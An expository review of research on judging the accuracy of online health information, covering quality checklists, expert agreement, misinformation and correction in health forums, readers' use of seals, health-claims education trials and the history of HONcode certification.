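Much of the disagreement comes from how each team defined accuracy. Griffiths and Christensen gave points for guideline recommendations that a site endorsed, so a site that left out a recommendation scored the same as one that got it wrong. Kunst and colleagues also measured accuracy as the share of guideline statements that a site included. A short page with five correct sentences about ankle sprains would count as inaccurate on that scale.

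These scores largely measure completeness. *Evaluation of the Accuracy, Credibility, and Readability of Statin-Related Websites* examined pages about cholesterol-lowering drugs. No site contradicted any item on the study's accuracy checklist, so sites lost marks only for missing or incomplete information. Wikipedia, whose articles have no named author, got the highest score.

DISCERN also rewards completeness, through its questions on treatment, so a long, thorough page will tend to do well both on DISCERN and on a count of guideline statements. Completeness matters because a patient who never learns about a treatment can't choose it. But a complete page can still contain false statements, which are what the breast cancer study measured. A high DISCERN score is decent evidence that a page covers its topic, but much weaker evidence that it has no errors.

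The choice of sites also affects how well the tools appear to work. Griffiths and Christensen picked three sites at each level of Google's rating from 0 to 7, and individuals owned 13 of the 24, so their sample ran from major organisations to obscure personal pages. The breast cancer pages all came from searches on popular engines, and about 95% had no errors. It's much easier to tell a hospital's site from a hobbyist's than to find the one hospital page with a wrong dose. A patient who uses a search engine mostly faces the harder task, so the correlations from the depression study probably overstate somewhat how well the tools would work for that patient.

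A page's topic was a better guide to its accuracy than whether it had an author and a date. In the breast cancer study, only information about complementary and alternative medicine was clearly associated with errors, with an odds ratio of 15.6. If 2% of pages without such information contained an error, that ratio would mean that about 24% of pages with it did. The review of dietary advice also reports that 80% of sites owned by alternative health practitioners contained inaccuracies.

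This helps to explain the failure on herb sites, since an enthusiast for St John's wort can meet the provenance criteria as easily as anyone else. Walji and colleagues also had a problem with their measure of missing information. They looked for absent warnings, side effects and drug interactions, and 145 of the 150 sites had left something out. With only five complete sites to find, hardly any criterion could have shown a relationship, good or bad. (Four of the five belonged to commercial businesses, and two of those sold products.)

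### A warning sign when errors are rare

A warning sign associated with errors may still be of little use to a reader, depending on how common errors are. Suppose a feature is three times as common on pages with errors as on pages without them, which is a likelihood ratio of 3. This figure is hypothetical, and generous given how the real criteria performed.

Of the breast cancer pages, 5.2% had errors, so the odds of an error before checking for the sign are 5.2 to 94.8, or about 0.055. Finding the sign multiplies those odds by 3, to 0.165. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability of an error, 0.165 ÷ 1.165, or about 14%, so a page with the sign is still far more likely to be accurate than not.

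The same calculation is easier to follow with page counts. Suppose the sign appears on 60% of pages with errors and 20% of pages without them. We can then compare 1,000 breast cancer pages with 1,000 herb pages, where a quarter of the herb pages make harmful statements.

| Out of 1,000 pages | Breast cancer | Herbs |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with errors | 52 | 250 |
| Pages with errors that have the sign | 31 | 150 |
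| Sound pages that have the sign | 190 | 150 |
| Chance that a page with the sign has errors | 14% | 50% |

A reader who avoided every breast cancer page with the sign would skip 31 inaccurate pages but also 190 accurate ones, and 21 inaccurate pages would remain. The sign would need a likelihood ratio of about 18 for a breast cancer page that has it to have an even chance of being inaccurate, compared with 3 for a herb page.

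So a checklist is most useful where bad information is common. The readers who need one generally don't know how common bad information is, and very often researchers don't either. Even studies of the same disease can produce very different figures. *Quality of web-based information about the coronavirus disease 2019*, a review of research from the first year of the pandemic, found four studies in which between 28% and 58% of websites contained inaccurate statements, and two in which fewer than 10% did.

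### How far the experts agreed

All these tests depend on somebody knowing which pages are right. Many early surveys relied on one doctor to decide. In *Reliability of Health Information on the Internet*, Craigie, Loader and colleagues (2002) tested how reliable one doctor's judgment was by asking five doctors to grade the same 18 discussion threads from an online newsgroup for people with a chronic illness. The doctors worked in the same specialist unit, had at least five years' experience of the illness, and had designed the grading scale themselves. The scale for replies ran from A for excellent, evidence-based information to F for possibly dangerous information.

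Even so, kappa was only 0.243 for the replies. For the messages that opened the threads, most of them questions, it was 0.024, or practically no agreement beyond chance. This was unweighted kappa, which counts two close grades as the same disagreement as two distant ones. Craigie and colleagues considered it unsuitable for a graded scale but included it because other researchers often use it. Measures that accounted for the order of the grades showed more agreement on the replies, though it varied widely between pairs of doctors.

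They also calculated how reliable an average of several doctors' grades would be, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reliability was 0.78 for all five doctors and 0.59 for two. The same formula gives about 0.41 for a single doctor.

Noise like this can hide a real relationship. If a checklist measured accuracy perfectly but was tested against the opinion of one doctor with a reliability of 0.41, the expected correlation would be the square root of 0.41, or about 0.64, and the checklist would look mediocre. Some of the disappointing results for quality criteria may therefore be partly due to unreliable grading.

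A written answer key helps graders a lot. The two professionals who scored the depression sites against the Oxford guideline produced scores with a correlation of 0.94. But the key may be wrong or out of date, which was Wyatt's objection to the textbook in the 1997 fever survey, and it can't settle every judgement. Walji and colleagues gave two further reviewers a list of critical facts about each herb and had them check 30 of the sites. The two agreed on 26, but almost all of these were sites that neither thought harmful. The published agreement figures imply that each reviewer found harmful statements on three sites, and that they had only one of those sites in common. After they discussed their differences, their verdicts matched the original reviewers' on 28 of the 30 sites.

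Raters can also disagree about simple features of a page. In *Usability of quality measures for online health information*, Bernstam, Sagaram and colleagues (2005) had two people check 42 alternative medicine sites against 22 popular criteria, and agreement was poor on eight of the criteria. The team then wrote precise definitions, reduced the number of possible answers and specified where on a site to look. After that, agreement was acceptable on 18 of the 22 criteria. It was still too low on the other four, and a criterion that two careful people can't apply in the same way is unlikely to track accuracy.

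### How much harm was documented

Doctors worried about inaccurate pages because they expected patients to get hurt. Crocco, Villasis-Keever and Jadad (2002), in *Analysis of Cases of Harm Associated With Use of Health Information*, searched five databases for reports of such harm. They screened 1,512 abstracts, read 186 papers in full, and found three that described at least one case. One was about two people who suffered emotional harm after poor internet searches, another was about poisoned dogs, and the third was about a cancer patient whose liver and kidneys failed after the patient found misinformation online about the use of a medication.

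Crocco and colleagues suggested that they may have found so few cases because the risk is low, because cases go unreported, or because of some bias. Underreporting seems very likely to be part of the reason. A doctor who treats a patient for an overdose may never ask where the patient read about the dose, and few doctors write up the cases they see. Someone who delays seeing a doctor because of a reassuring web page may not connect the page with what happened later.

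It can also be hard to say how much of the harm to blame on the web. *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2002), by the same three authors, describes a one-year-old boy with diarrhoea. An emergency physician had given his family inaccurate advice, and the internet made matters worse by supplying the same advice. Checking for an author with medical credentials would not have protected the boy, since a doctor had already given that advice in person.

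Surveys suggest that harm was more common than the case reports imply, but much less common than benefit. In a 2010 survey reported by The Health Care Blog (2012), 3% of US adults said that they or someone they knew had been harmed by following medical advice or health information found online, and 1% described the harm as serious, while 30% reported that someone had been helped. The 3% can't be read as a rate of injury, because several respondents may have been describing the same person and nobody checked what had caused the harm. Still, the medical literature up to early 2001 had yielded three papers reporting harm, one of them about dogs, whereas 3% of American adults was about seven million people.

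## How were health forums judged, and what corrected their errors?

Patients were advising one another on newsgroups and mailing lists before most of them had used the web. Later they moved to Reddit, Facebook and parenting sites such as Mumsnet. Nobody checks a forum reply before it appears, so the main protection against a bad answer is that other readers can object to it. A few researchers have measured how often they do.

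### Why page checklists fitted forums badly

Suppose a parent posts that their eight-week-old has a fever, and a stranger replies, "Take her to A&E now." The reply is right, but it would do badly on the JAMA benchmarks and most of DISCERN because it has no named author or references and mentions no other treatments or risks. In *The “Loci” of Misinformation and Its Correction*, Bizzotto, Schulz and de Bruijn (2023) examined 144 threads from two Italian Facebook groups on mental health and found no misinformation in any of the 167 replies that sent someone to a health professional.

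A member may also accurately repeat what their doctor told them, but that advice was for their own case and may be wrong for the person who asked.

The bigger difficulty is that people read whole threads, which can be better than their worst posts. On Mumsnet, a parent asked whether five months was too young to deliberately expose a baby to chickenpox. Some parents saw little harm in it, while others called it dangerous. The parent eventually concluded that the best age to catch it was between two and six. A grader who marked each reply separately would have recorded some bad advice but missed the parent's conclusion.

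Early researchers had no agreed method for judging health forums. In the 2000 review *A framework for evaluating e-health*, Eysenbach found seven studies of mailing lists or newsgroups, which used three methods. Two teams collected messages and checked their accuracy. Two posted a test question and graded the replies. The other three added up the impact factors of the journals that had published the contributors' research (a journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its recent articles receive). This last method judged a list purely by provenance, so a list of well-informed patients with no published research would score zero.

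The HONcode had the same trouble with websites that let users contribute. Half of websites did so by 2008, according to an interview with Celia Boyer of Health On the Net in The Health Care Blog's *Health on the Net Foundation Goes Web 2.0* (2010). The foundation issued separate guidelines for such sites in early 2009. Researchers still apply checklists made for web pages to forums. *Quality and Misinformation About Health Conditions in Online Peer Support Groups* (Treadgold, Coulson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 articles and found no tool designed for peer groups.

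### How much of the advice was wrong

Published error rates vary widely. Hoch, Norris and colleagues (*Information exchange in an epilepsy forum on the World Wide Web*, 1999) read 155 posts and 342 responses on a forum that their own hospital service hosted, and judged 6% of the information objectively inaccurate. Esquivel, Meric-Bernstam and Bernstam (*Accuracy and self correction of information*, 2006) studied an unmoderated breast cancer mailing list. A GP on the team read 4,600 posts from early 2005 and picked out 32 doubtful statements. The other two clinicians checked these against the literature, and all three agreed that 10 were false or misleading, or 0.22% of posts. In the Italian Facebook groups, 26% of statements contained misinformation.

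Much of this gap comes from the definitions. Esquivel and colleagues ignored anything phrased as an opinion or a question, so "I believe it's safe to stop the tablets early" would not have counted. Bizzotto and colleagues counted even a member's suggestion that someone else might have an anxiety disorder as misinformation, on the grounds that the member was in no position to say. Such statements made up 56% of their misinformation. Their category for false medical content held 118 of the 1,534 statements, or just under 8%, which is close to the epilepsy figure.

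A forum's error rate also depends on which posts are counted. Many posts offer sympathy and contain little that could be wrong. In the Italian groups, 9% of the replies offering emotional support contained misinformation, compared with 57% of those stating facts. An error rate for all posts therefore understates how often the factual advice is wrong.

*Accuracy of online discussion forums on common childhood ailments* (Farrell, 2018) counted only replies that gave advice. On two American parenting sites, BabyCenter and What to Expect, 54% and 47% of the advice agreed at least partly with evidence-based references for clinicians, while 16% and 6% contradicted them. The references contained nothing for or against about a quarter of the advice, often because it concerned natural remedies. Ten pieces of advice were about fever, the subject of the 1997 web survey, and the references contradicted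 none of them. Farrell, a librarian, made all these judgements alone. The study also excluded vaccination because it is prevention rather than treatment, although parents' forums are probably most likely to be wrong on that topic.

Studies of forums for other conditions found worse information. Treadgold and colleagues found more reports of poor information than of good, and the studies of heart failure and sickle cell disease rated most of what members exchanged as low in quality or inaccurate. *Analysis of Answers to Queries among Anonymous Users with Gastroenterological Problems* reports a substantial number of potentially harmful replies on another forum, including some that disregarded alarm symptoms.

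In *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums* (2016), Cole, Watkins and Kleine asked 17 people, eight of them doctors, to assess 25 whole threads on HIV, diabetes and chickenpox from Reddit, Mumsnet and the health site Patient. The assessors marked each thread from 1 (best) to 5 for accuracy, completeness, good sense, usefulness and whether a reader would act appropriately. Of 78 complete assessments, 63 totalled 15 or less, which the team called high or reasonably high quality. That label is generous, because a thread given the middle mark on all five measures scores 15. The team had also rejected questions with fewer than two replies.

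The assessors often disagreed about how bad a thread was. One doctor gave the chickenpox thread 10 and another gave it 23, close to the worst possible total. Two of the doctors had 16 threads in common. They agreed fairly well on which threads were better, with a correlation of about 0.75 between their published totals, but less well on what was acceptable, as one was harsher by three points on average.

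### Corrections by other members

Members of the breast cancer list corrected seven of the ten false or misleading statements, taking four and a half hours on average and just over nine at most. Six people made the corrections, so the list did not depend on a single expert, and three of the six had posted false statements themselves. With only ten errors, the underlying correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

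The list was also well suited to correction. It had about 500 members and 40 posts a day, and every member received every message by email, so a correction reached the same people as the mistake. In a letter responding to the study, *Policing of information from internet breast cancer list*, Dhatariya (2006) objected that breast cancer is common and gets a lot of attention, and reported seeing a great deal of ignorance about rarer conditions.

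Correction was much less common in the Italian groups. Of the 113 threads with misinformation, 84 contained no correction. This probably overstates the problem, because the researchers collected only top-level comments. They would have missed corrections made in replies, which are the natural place to correct a comment on Facebook.

Some questions get no response. *AskDoc* (2025) collected posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where doctors answer questions, between January 2020 and May 2022. Nearly half (48.6%) had no comments apart from an automatic message.

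### Moderators, votes and badges

Bizzotto and colleagues chose one group that experts ran and one that patients ran.

| | Patient-run group | Expert-run group |
|---|---|---|
| Statements with misinformation | 224 of 692 (32%) | 177 of 842 (21%) |
| Threads with misinformation that someone corrected | 10 of 60 (17%) | 19 of 53 (36%) |
| False opening posts that someone corrected | 9 of 28 (32%) | 11 of 17 (65%) |

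The expert-run group did better throughout, but the comparison covered only one group of each kind, so the difference may have other causes. Moderators were more likely than members to correct people, but about a quarter of their own statements contained misinformation, about the same share as for members. Ordinary members wrote far more and made 72 of the 83 corrections. Moderators may also have deleted bad comments, which researchers could not count because deletions leave no trace.

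Moderators don't always see medical accuracy as their job. *Comparing Crowdsourcing and Friendsourcing* reports that in many communities they close clinical questions and tell the person to see a doctor. This prevents wrong answers, but it also prevents useful ones. *Lessons Learned for Online Health Community Moderator Roles* reports that some members of WebMD's communities complained that their moderators, who were health professionals, did not contribute medical expertise when it was needed.

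Voting takes readers almost no effort. On Reddit, votes move popular replies up the thread and unpopular ones down, which helps if voters can recognise good advice. The best evidence on whether they can comes from Community Notes, a feature of the social network X in which users write corrections to posts and rate each other's. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) used a language model to recheck health notes. Of the notes that users had rated helpful, 14% failed on correctness and 12% on relevance. Voters seem to have rewarded fluent writing, which would be worrying if people judged chatbot answers the same way.

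A badge identifies replies from clinicians. To get one on another Reddit forum, r/medical_advice, applicants upload a photo of their work badge beside their handwritten username, according to *Exploring the Use of Social Media for Medical Problem Solving*. Medical professionals wrote about 12% of the comments there. Nurses wrote just over half of those comments, and physicians wrote a fifth.

Badges are a provenance criterion, with the usual weakness that a qualified person can be wrong. The "Physician" tag on r/AskDocs also doesn't give a specialty, which a reader might want to know. But clinicians can notice when the question itself rests on a mistake, which an untrained reader often can't. *MedRedFlag* (2026) gathered more than 1,100 exchanges from r/AskDocs in which a verified clinician did this, to test whether language models do the same.

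### When the whole community is wrong

Peers can correct an error only if at least one of them knows better and is willing to say so. On Reddit's skincare forums, members often accept pseudoscientific recommendations as fact, according to *Use of Social Media for Patient Education in Dermatology*. *Identifying and Responding to Health Misinformation on Reddit Dermatology Forums* describes the danger that someone who posts a photo of a suspicious mole may hear from several people that it doesn't need to be examined.

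When a forum's members share a false belief, the usual safeguards can make matters worse. Votes move the belief to the top, and a member who objects may get voted down or leave. Readers often wait for a consensus before they believe a claim, which is sensible when the people replying have reached their views independently. But five people who learned the same myth on the same forum provide little more evidence than one.

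### A chat with no other readers

A private chat has none of these safeguards. If a chatbot tells a parent that a five-month-old can safely go to a chickenpox party, no other parent sees the answer and objects. The parent who asked is poorly placed to spot the error because they didn't know the answer themselves. Even if the error is corrected, the correction helps only the person in that chat, whereas a corrected forum thread stays up for the next parent who searches.

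A chatbot always replies within seconds, while half the people who asked questions on r/AskDocs got no answer. It may also be right more often than forum users. But even if it makes fewer errors, the people who receive them still need those errors corrected.

A second model could read each answer before or just after the user does, but the evidence for this comes from public posts. In *Beyond the Crowd*, a model checked relevance and correctness before helpfulness, and the dermatology researchers designed bots to find and answer misinformation in Reddit threads. Neither study shows how well a second model would catch errors in private medical chats.

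A second model checking the first one's answers would probably miss some errors, for two reasons. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, much as members of one forum may share false beliefs. And if the parent never mentioned that the baby is eight weeks old, the second model lacks that information too, although it could flag that nobody had asked. Checking also requires a reliable standard. In *Using Machine Learning–Based Approaches for the Detection and Classification*, a study of Reddit posts about the HPV vaccine, three people labelled posts as misinformation or not, and kappa between pairs of them was only 0.47 to 0.56. When people disagree this much, it is hard to show that a checker is right.

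Expert review of a sample avoids some of these problems, but its results soon go out of date. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, four medical practitioners rated 100 chatbot answers to questions from r/AskDocs and 50 replies from tagged physicians. The chatbot answers were collected in August 2025, so the ratings don't cover the models that OpenAI introduced in 2026.

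Small samples also miss rare errors. If 6% of answers were wrong, as on the epilepsy forum, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include some. At the breast cancer list's rate of 0.22%, the chance of including any would be only about one in five. When reviewers do find an error, the person who received the answer benefits only if the company tells them.

User reports would cover real conversations that outside experts can't see. There seem to be no published figures on how many wrong medical answers users report, but the forum studies suggest which ones users would miss. In 45 of the Italian threads, the misinformation was a false assumption in the opening post. Someone who holds such a belief is unlikely to report a chatbot for agreeing with it.

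Omissions are just as hard for a user to spot. In the study by Cole and colleagues, a GP gave one of the worst marks to a thread in which a person with HIV asked how others coped with depression, objecting that nobody had suggested professional help. Official incident reporting has the same limitation, because somebody must first realise that something went wrong.

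## Did readers use the seals, checklists and disclosures?

Someone reading a health page alone has no forum members to point out its mistakes, but may have an author's name, a date or a seal to help judge it. The people who designed the 1990s schemes assumed that readers would look at these, but by 2002 hardly anyone had watched readers to check.

### The Heidelberg study

In *How do consumers search for and appraise health information*, Eysenbach and Köhler (2002) compared what people said about judging health websites with what they did. In March 2001 they held three focus groups in Heidelberg, Germany, with 21 people who had already searched for health information online. Participants most often said they trusted sites that came from official bodies, looked professional, cited scientific references and used clear language. One saw no need to continue with a page last updated in 1998. Another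 wanted the federal health department or some other authority to check the content. Some also relied on signs that no checklist includes, such as a photograph of a likeable site owner or a treatment that was "natural, no chemistry".

Judging by most of these answers, the public wanted roughly what the JAMA benchmarks and the HONcode offered.

In September the team watched 17 people, six of whom had been in the focus groups, search the web in a laboratory. Each got about eight questions that people had sent to an online doctor service, such as whether a traveller to Australia needs to take malaria tablets. They had up to 20 minutes per question and could search as they would at home. They thought aloud while software logged the pages they visited.

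None of the participants opened an "about us" page or read a disclaimer or disclosure statement. Some of the sites carried the HONcode logo, but nobody clicked on it. After the searches, the team asked 12 of the participants where each answer had come from. They could name the website or the organisation behind it for only 18 of 86 answers (21%), and the kind of organisation, such as a university or a company, for only 20. The sites had disclosed this information in every case.

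Participants made 289 clicks on search results, 97.2% of them on the first ten results and 71% on the first five. They stayed on a website for a median of 37 seconds, which would leave just over two seconds for each of the 16 DISCERN questions.

Still, the readers found a page with an answer to 129 of the 136 questions, in under six minutes on average. The researchers did not grade the answers, but they came across no gross misinformation and thought that wrong answers were more often due to misunderstanding than to misinformation. So skipping the disclosures probably did these readers little harm, especially since such signs were only weakly related to accuracy on the pages that popular search engines returned.

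Abortion law was an exception. When participants looked up whether a 16-year-old needs her parents' agreement, six searches ended on an Austrian or Swiss website, and the participant realised this in only half of these cases. The information may have been correct for Austria but wrong for Germany, and checking who ran the site would have revealed the problem.

### What the study could have missed

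With only 17 participants, Eysenbach and Köhler could have missed a habit shared by as many as one reader in six. The participants also had no stake in the answers. Someone whose own child is ill might check more carefully, or might be too frightened to check at all. The researchers told participants to take their time, but couldn't rule out that they felt rushed. The sample was probably more experienced than average, since people had volunteered and three were nurses, although the nurses did no better than the others.

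The question about sources partly tested memory, because a participant working at the average speed had been searching for about 45 minutes before the interview. Some may have noticed a university's name, taken it into account and then forgotten it. The lack of clicks on the HONcode logo is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a reader can feel reassured by the logo without clicking on it.

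### Did later studies agree?

A much larger American study found a similar gap between what people say and what they do. In a national poll published in April 2002, internet users said that features such as a privacy policy were vital to a site's credibility. Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues (2002), in *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?*, then asked 2,684 people to judge the credibility of two real websites each and comment on it. People mentioned the site's visual design in 46.1% of comments (41.8% for health sites). Only 8.8% of comments mentioned who ran the site, 2.3% its sponsors, and under 1% its privacy policy.

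These people knew they were supposed to be judging credibility, so ordinary readers probably look even less closely. But the comments include only what people thought worth writing down. Another 14.1% of the comments mentioned the site's name or reputation. That is also a judgement about the source, and readers who already know a hospital can make it without reading its "about us" page.

Evidence from search logs also suggests that a site's name matters. *Web Use for Symptom Appraisal of Physical Health Conditions*, a 2017 review, cites a study in which well-known sites such as WebMD attracted more clicks after people searched for symptoms. It also describes a study in which 79 adults aged 50 and over thought aloud while trying to diagnose an imaginary patient. Only 25% mentioned the credibility of a source. Most of the participants had been to university, so the figure could be lower in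 the general population.

Dubowicz and Schulz (2015), in *Medical Information on the Internet*, came closest to repeating the Heidelberg experiment, with somewhat different results. They had students observe 42 people, many of them in coffee shops, searching for information on sleeping disorders. All of them started at Google, but only ten kept to the first page of results, and about 15 stressed in interviews that a credible author mattered to them. People may have looked further because the task was broader than finding one fact about malaria. Their comments about authors are again self-reports, and don't show that they checked who wrote a page.

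People have continued to describe how they judge health websites in much the same way. *Consumer Evaluation of the Quality of Online Health Information* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 37 studies and listed 25 criteria that consumers use, along with 165 features of a page that they take as signs of quality. The most widely reported signs included the site's owner, agreement between several sources, the writing, adverts, authorship and design. The review only covered studies in which consumers described their own judgements. It therefore confirms what the focus groups said, but it isn't strong evidence against the Heidelberg result because it can't show what people do online.

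Some people may not know how they choose online information. In the Sydney focus groups reported in *How do Consumers Search for and Appraise Information on Medicines* (Peterson, 2003), most of the 46 participants were sceptical about online information but had not paid conscious attention to how they selected it. Many of those interviewed for *How People Use Web-Based Parenting Information to Support Others* (2023) said they clicked on the first few links or on names they recognised. Most searches are probably closer to this than to checking each site against a list of 25 criteria.

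### How a seal could fail

Fogg and colleagues explained the gap by separating what people notice on a site from how they interpret it. A privacy policy that people never notice can't affect their judgement, however important they say it is.

A seal has to get through a few more steps. The reader must see it, understand what it certifies, believe it, and then make a different choice because of it. The losses multiply, so if half of readers got through each of these four steps, the seal would change the choice of only one reader in 16. (The half is made up, and there is evidence on each step.)

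#### Seeing it

The best evidence on whether readers see a seal comes from an eye-tracking experiment. Harris, Sillence and Briggs (2009), in *The Effect of Credibility-Related Design Cues on Responses to a Web-Based Message*, showed 85 women, mostly psychology students, a two-page website about alcohol and breast cancer risk. The text was the same in both versions of the site, but one carried the HONcode seal and the TRUSTe privacy seal, while the other had adverts, drug company sponsorship and a donation button.

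The HONcode seal received 0.95% of the viewing time and the TRUSTe seal 1.8%, compared with 12.8% for the site's own logo in the same version. The date of the last update received 0.18% in one version and 0.00% in the other, although currency is one of the four JAMA benchmarks.

Readers may need only a glance to recognize a familiar logo, so the seals could have influenced them despite these percentages. But the donation button, which took the TRUSTe seal's place in one version of the page, got 5% of viewing time, so position wasn't the only reason readers spent little time on the seal.

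#### Understanding it

Readers who do see a seal may think it means more than it does. In *Health information seals of approval*, Burkell (2004) asked 61 first-year students to rate, from 1 to 10, how likely each of 28 criteria was to count towards a seal for health websites. The highest average rating, 9.5, was for information that is "accurate, reliable, and error-free". Most seals at the time instead checked features such as provenance.

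The students also tended to expect a seal to cover whatever they felt least able to judge themselves. Across the 28 criteria, confidence in judging a criterion correlated at −0.79 with expecting a seal to cover it. This expectation is sensible, since readers need little help with things like spelling mistakes. But it means they would be relying on the HONcode for medical accuracy, which it did not rate.

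Burkell's students saw made-up seals, and they may have expected a lot from any seal. Even an attractive design averaged 5.5. Still, the ranking is clear, and a seal that readers misunderstand in this way could do harm if they noticed it and stopped checking for themselves.

Readers can misread disclosures too. Some people in Peterson's focus groups saw a drug company's information as the "official" account of a medicine, while others preferred sources they considered impartial, such as governments. Harris and colleagues report from their earlier research that people frequently rejected drug company sites because they looked commercial, even though health experts often rated the content highly. So the same disclosure can raise one reader's trust and lower another's, and neither reaction is good evidence of whether the page is accurate.

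#### Believing it

The most direct test of whether a seal makes a page more believable is *The impact of displayed awards on the credibility and retention* (Shon, Marshall and Musen, 2000). The researchers recruited people from internet newsgroups and showed them a page about the supposed health benefits of shark cartilage, randomly assigning whether each person's page displayed a medical award. Across 137 completed responses, the award had no significant effect on how credible people found the page or how much of it they remembered.

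The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. With two equal groups, it could reliably have detected only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more. The result is partly good news because the page was inaccurate and the badge did not make it noticeably more persuasive. The highly educated participants found the claims slightly believable even without a badge.

*The effect of source credibility on consumers' perceptions* (2006) also found no benefit from naming a reputable source. The researchers gave 519 people in an Ohio city one of three messages about preventing lung cancer, attributed to a highly credible national organisation or a generic web page. The source made no significant difference to ratings of trustworthiness, truthfulness, readability or completeness. Each comparison involved fewer than 200 people, so this study could also have missed a small effect. But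 it tested source labels outside a laboratory, on a subject where readers might be expected to care who wrote the message.

Labels can affect how readers judge a site, however. In the eye-tracking experiment, women who saw the seals rated the site as more impartial, at 13.5 points compared with 12.3 on a scale from 4 to 20. Their version of the site also lacked the adverts, which could explain the difference as much as the seals do.

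*Virtual lab coats* (2024), an experiment with social media posts, provides clearer evidence. A badge showing that the author had a medical credential made both the author and the message seem more credible. On the study's scale, the badge's effect on the credibility of a medical message was 1.0 when people responded intuitively and 3.0 when they gave an informed response.

The medical badge also made posts about household matters more credible, by nearly as much. The effect on an informed response was 2.7, so people seem to have given the author credit for unrelated expertise. A badge may influence readers more on a short post by a stranger than on a web page, where the design, logo and writing also draw their attention.

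#### Changing a choice

Readers choose a page from a list of search results, and the order of that list, which search companies control, affects their choice. They usually can't see a seal until they have clicked. The seal could still persuade them to stay or leave, but the people Dubowicz and Schulz interviewed mostly gave other reasons. They stayed for a friendly layout and good content, and left because of adverts, pop-ups or information that was too general or too specific.

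Labels in the search results don't always work either. *Internet-Based Health Information–Seeking Behavior of Students Aged 12 to 14 Years* (2020) followed 14 pupils, who searched in much the same way however competent they rated themselves. Almost half of the 85 pages they visited were doctors' commercial homepages that appeared at the top of the results as labelled adverts. By contrast, the adults in the sleeping disorder study ignored sponsored links, so age or experience may make a difference.

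Only Harris and colleagues found any sign that seals changed what people did about their health. Straight after viewing the website, women who had seen the seals did not differ from the others in their beliefs, sense of risk or intention to drink less. A week later, those who had seen the seals reported drinking 1.3 units less on average than before (a unit is about half a pint of beer), while the others reported drinking 0.6 units more. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant overall, but it was significantly larger among heavier drinkers.

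This is weak evidence for seals. The page with the seals also named the NHS as its sponsor, and it was compared with a page full of adverts and drug company branding, not with a plain page. After a week, the heavier drinkers were less convinced that alcohol was linked to breast cancer, particularly if they had seen the seals, so it's hard to see how the seals could have made them drink less by making the message more convincing.

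### Could people learn to judge health claims?

Another approach is to teach readers to judge the information themselves, and the results are better. After their observations, Dubowicz and Schulz ran an experiment in which 454 people had to spend at least four minutes on either a good or a poor website about sleeping disorders. People rated the good site as clearly more credible, even though the team had removed its quality certificates. They may have been responding to appearance, since there was only one site of each kind and the poor one mixed adverts with its links.

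The strongest evidence on teaching comes from the Informed Health Choices project. Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year*, combined three of its trials, covering 244 schools in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda. Teachers in half the schools attended a two- or three-day workshop and then taught ten 40-minute lessons on health claims. The other schools kept to their usual curriculum. At the end of term, the share of students who passed a test was 33.3 percentage points higher in the schools that taught the lessons.

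Semakula, Nsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of the Informed Health Choices podcast on the ability of parents*, tested a podcast on similar ideas with parents in Uganda. Research assistants visited each parent weekly for seven to ten weeks and played two episodes at a time. Parents in the comparison group heard ordinary public health announcements. The podcast also produced a large improvement at first.

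Both teams tested people again a year later. Each test had 18 multiple-choice questions, though the pass marks were different.

| Result after one year | School lessons | Podcast for parents |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 8,298 | 523 |
| Pass mark | 9 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Passed, with teaching | 52.6% | 47.2% |
| Passed, without teaching | 28.7% | 39.5% |
| Adjusted difference | 25.6 points | 9.8 points |
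| Average correct answers, with teaching | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| Average correct answers, without teaching | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| Correct answers expected from guessing | 6.0 | 6.7 |

The effect of the school lessons lasted well. The 25.6-point difference was about three-quarters of the original, although 27% of the students missed the second test, which makes the result less certain. The podcast's effect faded much more. The share of listeners who passed had fallen by a third, and the true difference from the comparison group could have been anywhere from about 1 to 19 points. Semakula and colleagues suggested more active practice, which the school lessons may have provided.

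The pass rates make these gains look larger than the average scores do. A year later, the lessons had raised scores by about two correct answers out of 18, and the podcast by about one. Only 15.5% of the students who had taken the lessons got at least 14 right, compared with 2.4% of the others. Many of the teachers had also needed the training, since only 61.5% of those in the comparison schools passed the students' test.

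A test also prompts readers to judge each claim. Someone searching for a quick answer has to remember to question what they read, which the people in Heidelberg mostly didn't do. Even so, these were large randomised trials whose effects were still present a year later, which is much more than any trial of a seal has produced.

The project's lessons and podcast also taught reasoning, such as how to tell whether a claim rests on a fair comparison between treatments or just on someone's personal experience. This is quite different from looking for an author and a date. One podcast episode explained that an expert or authority's opinion is not enough on its own to show that a treatment works. A parent who remembered that episode would have good reason not to rely on a seal.

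## Why did certification stay marginal, and who sorted health pages instead?

Health On the Net (HON), the foundation behind the HONcode, grew out of a conference in September 1995 and registered in Geneva the following May. It launched the code in 1996, certified thousands of websites, and closed on 15 December 2022. HON outlasted many rivals but never certified more than a small part of the health web. Most readers relied on search engines, which ranked pages without requiring their owners to apply.

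### How a site got the seal

In the early years, HON had limited control over who displayed its logo. *Debate about evaluation and monitoring of sites carrying the HON-Logo* (Nater, Boyer and Eysenbach, 2000) records a dispute about this between Nater and Boyer, who worked for HON, and Eysenbach, who edited the journal and coordinated another certification project. Eysenbach had illustrated an editorial with a quack site that carried the logo. HON replied that it had already made the site remove the logo, that it reviewed every applicant, and that as a last resort it could cut the link between a site's logo and HON's records. But anyone could copy the image without the link, and a reader would notice only by clicking on it.

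*Evolution of health web certification through the HONcode experience* (Boyer, Baujard and Geissbuhler, 2011) describes a stricter procedure. After a site's owner filled in a form, HON's experts checked the site against the eight principles and listed what was missing. Once the owner made the changes, HON issued a unique seal, valid for a year. HON kept the seal's image on its own server so it could alter the seal if the certificate lapsed. Readers could complain through the certificate, and HON aimed to deal with complaints within two weeks.

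HON would have asked the hospital with the invented fever page to add a funding statement, but the hospital could then have received the seal with the overdose still on the page.

By the end of 2010, HON, a small foundation, had certified more than 7,400 sites in 102 countries, but there were far more health sites. *Review Of Internet Health Information Quality Initiatives* (Risk and Dzenowagis, 2001) cited an estimate of over 100,000 when just over 3,000, or about 3%, carried the HONcode logo.

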